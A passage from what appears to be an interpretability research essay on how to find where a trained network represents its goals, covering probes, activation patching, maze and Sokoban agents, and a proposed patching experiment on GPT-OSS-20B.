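Researchers can train a probe for facts on statements they know to be true or false, and a probe for plans on records of what the agent does next. They have no comparable source of labels for goals, because they usually don't know what goals a trained network has. They can label runs with the goal stated in the prompt, but a probe might then detect the instruction whether or not the model was following it.

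Probes and patches also depend on differences between runs. The cheese's location changes from maze to maze, so researchers can look for activations that change with it. A goal that is the same in every run produces no such difference. It may be in the weights, as the Sokoban network's goal seems to be. Finding it there requires understanding how the network chooses its actions.

A goal may also have no single location. Mini and colleagues describe the maze network's goals as "redundant, distributed, and retargetable", and found that which goal the network pursued depended on the maze. A network could consist of many tendencies that each apply in certain situations, such as "approach nearby cheese" and "otherwise go up and right". Together, these might look like the pursuit of a goal even if no part of the network represents the outcome. In a language model, the goal might instead be in the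 prompt, with the network supplying only a general tendency to follow instructions. Or, if the persona selection model is right, the goal might belong to the character the network is simulating.

GPT-OSS-20B would be a good model for testing this, because researchers can change its goal without changing the grid. They could tell it to reach the key in one run and the goal square in another, then patch activations from the first run into the second. The two runs should use different grids, so that a plan copied from the first wouldn't work in the second. If the patch carries the goal, the model should go to the key in any grid, including one with new walls, while probes still decode the correct positions of the key and the goal square. If this requires patching nearly every layer, the goal is probably distributed across the network. If patching a small part of one layer is enough, that part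 would be a much better candidate for a goal than anything these studies have found.
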